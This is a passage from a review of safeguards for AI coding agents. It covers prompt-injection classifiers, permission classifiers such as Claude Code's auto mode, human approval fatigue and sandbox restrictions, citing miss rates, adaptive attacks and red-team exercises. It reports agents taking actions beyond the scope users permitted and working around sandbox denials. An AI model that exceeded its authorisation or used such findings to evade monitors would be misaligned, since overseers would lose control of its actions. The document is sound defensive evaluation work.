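PromptGuard 2 did better than AlignmentCheck on Meta's private test data. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while AlignmentCheck detected 83% at 2.5%. On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 prevented only about 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 84% for AlignmentCheck. A classifier trained on known attacks can do very well on similar attacks and much worse on others, so its recall on the vendor's own data poorly predicts its performance in a company's repositories.

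### Screens that block ordinary work

Other classifiers cause far more tasks to fail. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a screen and 54.4% with a classifier called PIGuard. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but fewer than 10% of those attacks succeeded without it. Its protection also helps only when someone attacks, while it causes ordinary tasks to fail every working day.

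*CT0* (2026) compared two versions of a guard on 32 AgentDojo tasks, naming them System 1 and System 2 after a psychological theory of fast and deliberate thinking. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 ordinary tasks. With the System 1 version, 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With the System 2 version, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a more careful guard can avoid most of the false alarms.

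In the same experiment, a fixed text pattern blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent finished the user's task in only 18 of the attacked runs, compared with 42 without the pattern.

The pattern only had to detect two fixed attacks. *ROPE* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2 on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, using attacks that adapt to the defence, and found that it made almost no difference.

| Source | Screen | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the screen | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the screen |
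|---|---|---|---|
| Chennabasappa and colleagues; Vaughan | PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 17.6% → 1.75% | 47.7% → 42.7% |
| *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks | PIGuard | under 10% → 0% | 89.5% → 54.4% |
| *CT0* | System 1 guard | 25% → 6% | 72% → 41% |
| *CT0* | System 2 guard | 25% → 3% | 72% → 69% |
| *ROPE*, adaptive attacks | PromptGuard 2 | 52.5% → 49.7% | 65.8% → 62.6% |
| *ROPE*, adaptive attacks | PIGuard | 52.5% → 26.7% | 65.8% → 44.5% |

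Of the two classifiers in the *ROPE* rows, PromptGuard 2 rarely interferes with the agent's tasks but stops few attacks. PIGuard halves the number of successful attacks, but the agent completes about a third fewer tasks. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 8.2% of adaptive attacks still succeeded against PIGuard.

Even a perfect score on public prompt-injection benchmarks is weak evidence that screening works. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) checked both what an agent sends to its tools and what the tools return. This reduced attack success to zero, or to the lowest rate possible, on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. But they also found that such benchmarks use flawed measures of success and weak attacks.

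False alarms may be more common in programming than in office work, because repositories are full of legitimate instructions, such as setup guides and rules files, that a classifier could mistake for injections. None of the models tested on *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test for coding agents, produced a false positive, but the test has only ten harmless samples, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20%. It also measures how well the agents themselves respond to injections when the prompt warns them, not how well a separate screen works.

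### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more recent test, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The testers used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current in mid-July 2026. They ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and mode. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

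In auto mode, Claude Code scans content the agent retrieves and, if it looks like an injection, adds a warning before the model reads it. A permission classifier also checks the agent's actions. Codex's Auto-review mode is OpenAI's counterpart. The testers also ran both products with these checks off.

| Model | Checks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
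| Latest Claude models | Off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

The zeros are weak evidence that auto mode works, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates work out to 137 successes without Auto-review and 42 with it. The evaluation therefore provides better evidence for OpenAI's check than for Anthropic's, although far fewer attacks succeeded against Claude.

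The comparison between the vendors also has limits. Trajectory Labs built the browser integration that both products used, so the tests did not cover the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. This matters because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models, not everything that might protect a real deployment. It also says that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

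There were zero successes in 720 attempts, but the attempts were not all independent because each scenario was run ten times. If each scenario counts only once, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 4%. It would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running. The success rate of one attack isn't comparable with an average over 72 scenarios, but a company that expects determined attackers should give Rehberger's result more weight than the zeros, because such attackers would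 also look for one attack that works.

### The cost of scanning every turn

Coding sessions strain these screens because they involve far more text than a chat. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes this problem in Bedrock Guardrails, an Amazon cloud service that checks text for injections, personal data and keys. In its example, a team tests the service with two developers and has no trouble, but when all 15 developers start work at once, the system exceeds its request limit and code stops arriving halfway through.

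Model output arrives in pieces, and by default the AWS service checks it after every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function takes 100 checks. AWS counts usage in units of up to 1,000 characters for each type of safeguard, and a shorter piece still counts as a full unit. With three types of safeguard, the function uses 300 units in 50-character pieces but only 15 in 1,000-character pieces. But with larger pieces, more unsafe text can appear before a check stops it.

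A screen that reads the full input on every turn repeatedly scans old text, because the model doesn't retain earlier turns and the coding tool resends its instructions and the whole conversation each time. Suppose the instructions take up 4,000 characters, and in each turn the developer writes 200 characters and the model writes 5,000. Over 20 turns, the screen scans about 1.07 million characters, although only about 103,000 of them are new. The total scanned grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so longer sessions waste more computation.

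AWS recommends checking only at points where the risk changes: when the user's message arrives, when the finished code is ready, and before the tool saves or commits it. A file that hasn't changed since its last check doesn't need another. This avoids most repeated checks, but AWS's sample code for screening input covers only the user's new message. Web pages and bug reports that the agent retrieves enter the conversation as tool results, so a company that copies the sample also needs to check those separately.

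AWS's sample for checking finished code splits each file into blocks of 1,000 characters and checks each block separately. A key that spans two blocks could go undetected because neither half matches the pattern. Overlapping the blocks would solve this, though it would mean checking a little text twice.

PromptGuard 2 has to split text too, because it can read only 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends cutting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel to save time, but each added segment is another chance for error. A file of 20,000 tokens makes 40 segments. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about a third of harmless files that size. A company that screens large source files therefore needs a much lower false positive rate per segment than one that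 screens short chat messages.

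## Experiments with people on approving an agent's actions

Prompt screens check what an agent reads, but each command it proposes must also be approved or rejected. A coding tool asks the developer to decide in manual mode and uses a permission classifier in automatic mode. A careful developer may know things the classifier doesn't, such as which test database a colleague still needs. But an agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people who see mostly harmless commands tend to approve the next one without reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue. How well developers judge commands after many prompts therefore matters more to the choice of mode than how well they can judge a single command.

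### What developers approve without reading

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

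Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The volunteers reported their own behavior, so these figures don't show how many harmful actions were approved.

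The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

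Some tools offer to remember an approval so they don't have to ask again. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so a tool that turns it into a standing permission could make a careless habit permanent.

A narrower standing permission would limit the damage. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets users grant limited permissions, such as allowing file searches in one project folder instead of everywhere. In a test, 16 people gave these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones with ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. On recorded sessions, without live participants, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that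 went beyond what the user had allowed. The test with people was small, and preferring a prompt doesn't show that people read it more carefully.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the developer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar modes. Claude Code handles each proposed action in this order:

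1. **Fixed rules.** A deny rule blocks the action, and an explicit ask rule sends it to the developer. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets it run. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. **Low-risk actions.** Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. The developer can review and undo these edits later through version control.
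3. **The classifier.** It judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons through the case and decides.
4. **A blocked action.** The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user.
5. **Return to manual approval.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops.

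The classifier has its own hierarchy of rules, which Anthropic lets companies extend in plain language. Some rules block an action whatever the user wants. Others allow it if a listed exception applies or the user explicitly asks for it. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. In the upload task, auto mode would normally let the agent push its finished work, but the classifier should stop the push if the commit contains the access key.

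The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent's arguments from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps text injected into a web page or file from reaching it. The drawback is that the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent lists running jobs and then cancels one by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

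Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. On a set of actions that really went too far, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% because it cleared some that the first had correctly flagged.

At a 0.4% error rate, a session of 100 harmless calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. A block doesn't end the session, so the agent usually only has to make one more attempt. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions a possible small effect on token use, cost and delay but gives no figures. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on several plans.

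### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

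The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Because both judged the same 1,053 cases, their decisions can be paired:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode disagreed in 806 cases, and auto mode was right in 800 of them. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. The testers were a poor backup because they did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, stopping 6 of 116 (5%), than on those it caught, where they stopped 137 of 937 (15%).

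Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, since they let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might bring people back to the early rate of 17%, which is still poor.

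The setting probably made the testers less careful than developers at work. They had no codebase, customers or data of their own at risk. They didn't know the project, which makes it harder to notice that a command doesn't belong. They may also have assumed that the test environment was safe, and they had tasks to finish. On the other hand, they knew that someone was watching. Anthropic also describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so a tester who read the prompt should have had a good chance of noticing them.

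The 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate comes from different data and an earlier version. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If the testers saw variations on a short list, the classifier's score is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

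Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. An independent replication with developers working in their own repositories would be more convincing. Still, those developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so the result is good evidence against relying on routine approval. It is weak evidence about developers who carefully examine each action. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for such developers, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

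### When a model flags an action and a person decides

A tool could also combine the two by having a model flag risky actions and letting the user decide. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

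One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

| | Decides on every action | Model refers risky actions | Sets own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
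| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who then approved 46% of them. If the system had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. A model that only warns is therefore limited by the judgment of the person who reads the warning. Claude Code's classifier avoids this weakness by blocking actions itself and involving the user only after repeated blocks.

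Setting rules in advance didn't help, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group let through significantly more unrequested actions than the group that decided on every action, although Yan added some of its members after the original random assignment. Yan did not test the smaller difference between the first two groups for significance.

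These participants did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's experiment used only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. A developer sees many technical commands, few of which are dangerous. Many of the unrequested actions were also mild enough that participants may have wanted them. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

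### Figures from production

In Anthropic's records of real use, users behave much like the testers. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% when auto mode launched. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if only 2% deserved refusal. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. But plans are easier to read than commands and appear less often, and users may reject one simply because they want a change.

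Developers' settings show more clearly how many have stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and for most of them the rule permitted practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Many developers would therefore be likely to review nothing if they didn't use auto mode.

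Anthropic also compared the harm done in the two modes. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was and judged whether the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

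These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about six manual and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and the two modes would be about equally risky. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

Developers also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. If many developers do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more can go wrong in them. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they can't show how much safer it makes a given task.

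The same problem affects the productivity figure. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic did not assign the mode at random, and the developers who chose it may already have relied more on agents, worked on projects that suit long unattended runs, or shipped more code. Using agents may itself raise the count. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent went on to merge more pull requests. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of pull requests.

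According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. This could save developers time, but to measure how much, Anthropic would have to switch the mode on for a randomly chosen group and compare how long they and other developers took to do equivalent work.

### Why published miss rates differ so widely

The best-known figures for how often auto mode lets through an action it should have stopped look contradictory, but they count different things.

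| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | What it should have stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real actions in which the agent did more than the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, at launch | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks inserted into real sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
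| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond the permitted scope of an ambiguous request | 81% |

The 17% miss rate comes from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force push.

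The 7% comes from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. An obviously hostile action may be easier to identify than a helpful one that goes slightly too far.

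In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but deliberately left open which targets the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted scope (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

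The classifier's judgement accounts for only part of this figure, because 93 of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the violations and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload and don't think the two results contradict each other.

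*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November retest of newer versions of three products on the same 128 requests. Claude Code approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex 78 of 84 (93%). None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

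But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The classifier had no access to the rule, although it could have abstained.

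Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

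Stating the scope reduced both missed violations and wrongly blocked work, whereas a stricter check usually catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work. Stronger models did not have this effect. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 when a stronger OpenAI model made the decisions, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a separate test of whether guardrails respect authorisation, shows that the choice of model still matters. It compared eight guardrail configurations on 160 inputs, and only two made no mistakes.

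Stating the scope did not remove every error. Codex sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small. Claude Code's decisions also varied from run to run. In three runs on the same 24 actions under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the models lacked information. When Yang and colleagues ran several models through the same test procedure, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and also showing the models the output of earlier commands cut it to 2%. Claude Code withholds this output from its classifier to guard against injected text, so a vendor has to weigh that protection against errors about who owns what. Yang and colleagues did not test how adding the output would affect resistance to attack.

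The agents benefited from the extra sentence even more than the classifiers did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. However, the scope statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike instructions from a busy developer.

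A company can write permanent limits into CLAUDE.md, which both Claude and the auto-mode classifier read. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule set by an administrator, because it applies before the classifier runs and users can't override it.

The ambiguous requests also show an advantage of manual approval that the tester study could not measure. The person who made the request usually knows whose files the agent should delete, even if they didn't say so. Yang and colleagues did not have people judge the same actions, so it is unclear how often developers would use this knowledge rather than simply click "approve".

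### Trials that measure speed and security together

The fairest way to weigh a guardrail's security benefit against the time it adds would be to give some developers an assistant with the guardrail on and others the same assistant with it off, then measure how long they take and how secure their code is. Earlier experiments mostly tested whether people should use an assistant at all. In the best known, by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. Wu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to study how developers check an agent's work. Perry's experiment predates coding agents, so it is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how secure today's code is.

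Several later studies have parts of the necessary design:

- *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared 159 participants in three equal groups, with no AI, a free AI assistant or a paid one. It scored the security of the working solutions and recorded the time. Participants took 144 minutes on average, with no statistical difference between the groups. Fifty of the 53 people with paid AI produced working code, compared with 47 without AI and 41 with free AI.
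- *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had freelance developers work on Java security tasks with and without Copilot. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions to keep practice from distorting the comparison, and two reviewers checked every submission by hand because automatic tools were too unreliable.
- *HiLDe* (2025) came closest to testing help inside the assistant. It compared a normal coding assistant with one that showed developers alternative completions, counted the vulnerabilities in their final code and timed their work. But showing alternatives isn't the same as flagging or blocking unsafe code.

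No trial comparing developers' speed with and without guardrails has turned up, although one may exist. Yan's experiment timed people under different approval systems, but the participants weren't developers and the tasks took only minutes.

Asking developers whether a guardrail slows them down would be a poor substitute for timing their work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. Those tools are now old, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on developers' impressions. A useful trial would also need to last long enough for approval fatigue to set in, and to include occasional dangerous actions among many harmless ones. A short session full of obvious threats would make manual review look better than it is.

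## Experiments that run agents under enforced restrictions

Developers and permission classifiers can stop a harmful command only if they recognise it. Operating-system limits, such as those of a sandbox, apply to every program the agent starts, whatever the model intends. Three kinds are common:

- **A network allow-list.** Programs can reach only the addresses on the list.
- **A read-only filesystem.** Programs can read system files but can write only to the project and a few other folders.
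- **Reduced privileges.** The agent runs as an ordinary user, without the administrator (root) rights needed to install software for the whole machine or change its firewall.

In the upload task, these limits would stop a malicious installer from altering system files or sending the access key to an unlisted server, even if the install command looked harmless. They could also block a legitimate installer that needs to add a system library.

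*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that in July 2026 Codex had its own sandbox, Claude Code had one that users could turn on, and OpenCode had none.

### Boundary-Bench

Most coding benchmarks let agents do almost anything inside the test machine, so their scores may not carry over to a company that restricts its machines. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, introduced Boundary-Bench to measure the difference. They ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents complete by running commands, for example to compile a program or set up a server. Each model worked at three levels of restriction:

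1. **Control.** The agent has root rights, can write anywhere and can reach the whole internet.
2. **Non-root.** The agent is an ordinary user, but the network and filesystem stay open.
3. **Strictest.** The agent can also reach only 205 domains that developers commonly use, can write only to a few folders, and has no way to regain privileges. This level draws on security controls published by NIST, the American standards agency.

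Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the other four models in Terminus-2. The agents made three attempts per task at each level, for a total of 9,612 attempts. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only when a command failed with an ordinary system error.

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Model charges for 89 tasks, control → strictest |
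|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 → $123 (+167%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 → $59 (+29%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 → $375 (+19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 → $164 (+33%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 → $290 (+35%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 → $26 (+36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 → $30 (+23%) |
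| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 → $27 (+34%) |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 → $37 (+47%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 → $39 (+31%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 → $15 (+16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 → $138 (+21%) |

At the strictest level, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points and its cost rose by 16.0%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by just 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%.

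Most of the drop in success came from removing root rights. The average success rate across the 12 models fell from about 74% to 61% at the non-root level, then to 59% at the strictest level. One likely reason is that an ordinary user already can't change most system files, so making them read-only adds little.

Each result is for a model paired with a particular coding tool. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex, it lost 13.9 points instead of 7.1, and its cost roughly doubled. With only three attempts per task and no confidence intervals for the models' losses, small differences between models could be due to chance.

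### Tasks that the policy ruled out

Some of the failures were unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Davidovich and colleagues identified these tasks by first running each task's official solution under that policy. It still worked for 50 tasks, and for another 32 they wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy. Of the seven impossible tasks, six required writing to a protected location, for example to install a program in a system folder, and one required a file from Hugging Face, a site for AI models and datasets that was not on the allow-list.

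Without these seven tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. They also account for much of Grok's extra cost. Running them with Grok cost about $48 under the strictest policy, compared with just over $1 in the control runs. A spending limit on each task would reduce this kind of waste.

The audit also found faults in the tests. Five tests looked for a tool only in its usual system location and failed agents that had installed it elsewhere. After a correction, success on one of these tasks, building the database program SQLite, rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% in the control runs. The published losses are therefore slightly too high. The Hugging Face task had the opposite error, as 13 attempts passed by submitting the expected number even though the policy blocked the file needed to calculate it.

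The restrictions hurt agents most on tasks where the official solutions no longer worked. On the 50 tasks where the official solutions still worked, agents' success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance, and cost rose by an average of 14%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and cost was 2.6 times as high. Before restricting agents, a company could run its existing build and setup scripts under the planned policy, since agents will probably have trouble where the scripts fail.

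### What agents did after a denial

On the 82 tasks that remained possible, agents rarely gave up:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

At the strictest level, about 59% of the extra failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Most of the extra timeouts came from the models in Terminus-2. Almost all of the extra failures in Codex were wrong solutions.

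Davidovich and colleagues read 200 attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna at two tasks under the strictest policy to find out why costs rose. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. When the usual method failed, the agent typically built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data, and these workarounds explained almost all of the extra cost. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

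One statistics task required a package for the programming language R, but the allow-list excluded the usual sources. In 31 of 36 attempts, the request to the main source failed, and the agents tried others until they found the package in a permitted repository. They nearly always calculated the right result, but every attempt failed the test because the agents had installed the package where only their own script could find it.

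Of the 2,051 attempts at the strictest level with complete records, a third had at least one denial. Attempts with any network denials averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 privilege denials for attempts that had any. Some of the repeated network denials may have been automatic, since package installers often retry failed downloads.

The agents might have wasted less effort if they had known why a command failed. *ActPlane* (2026) tested operating-system limits that give the agent a reason for each refusal, and reported higher scores on 21 coding tasks than without enforcement. The test was small and a model did the scoring, but explanations are easy to add. A company could also list the permitted package sources in a rules file, though Boundary-Bench did not test this.

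### Harm prevented and work lost

Boundary-Bench contains no attacks, so it measures how much restrictions hinder agents' work but not how much harm they prevent. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted attacks in 23 coding tasks and ran six coding tools on them, all using the model GLM-5.2, with individual controls on and off. Automatic checks recorded which parts of each task the agent completed and which harmful effects occurred.

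| Control | Attack effects that occurred, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

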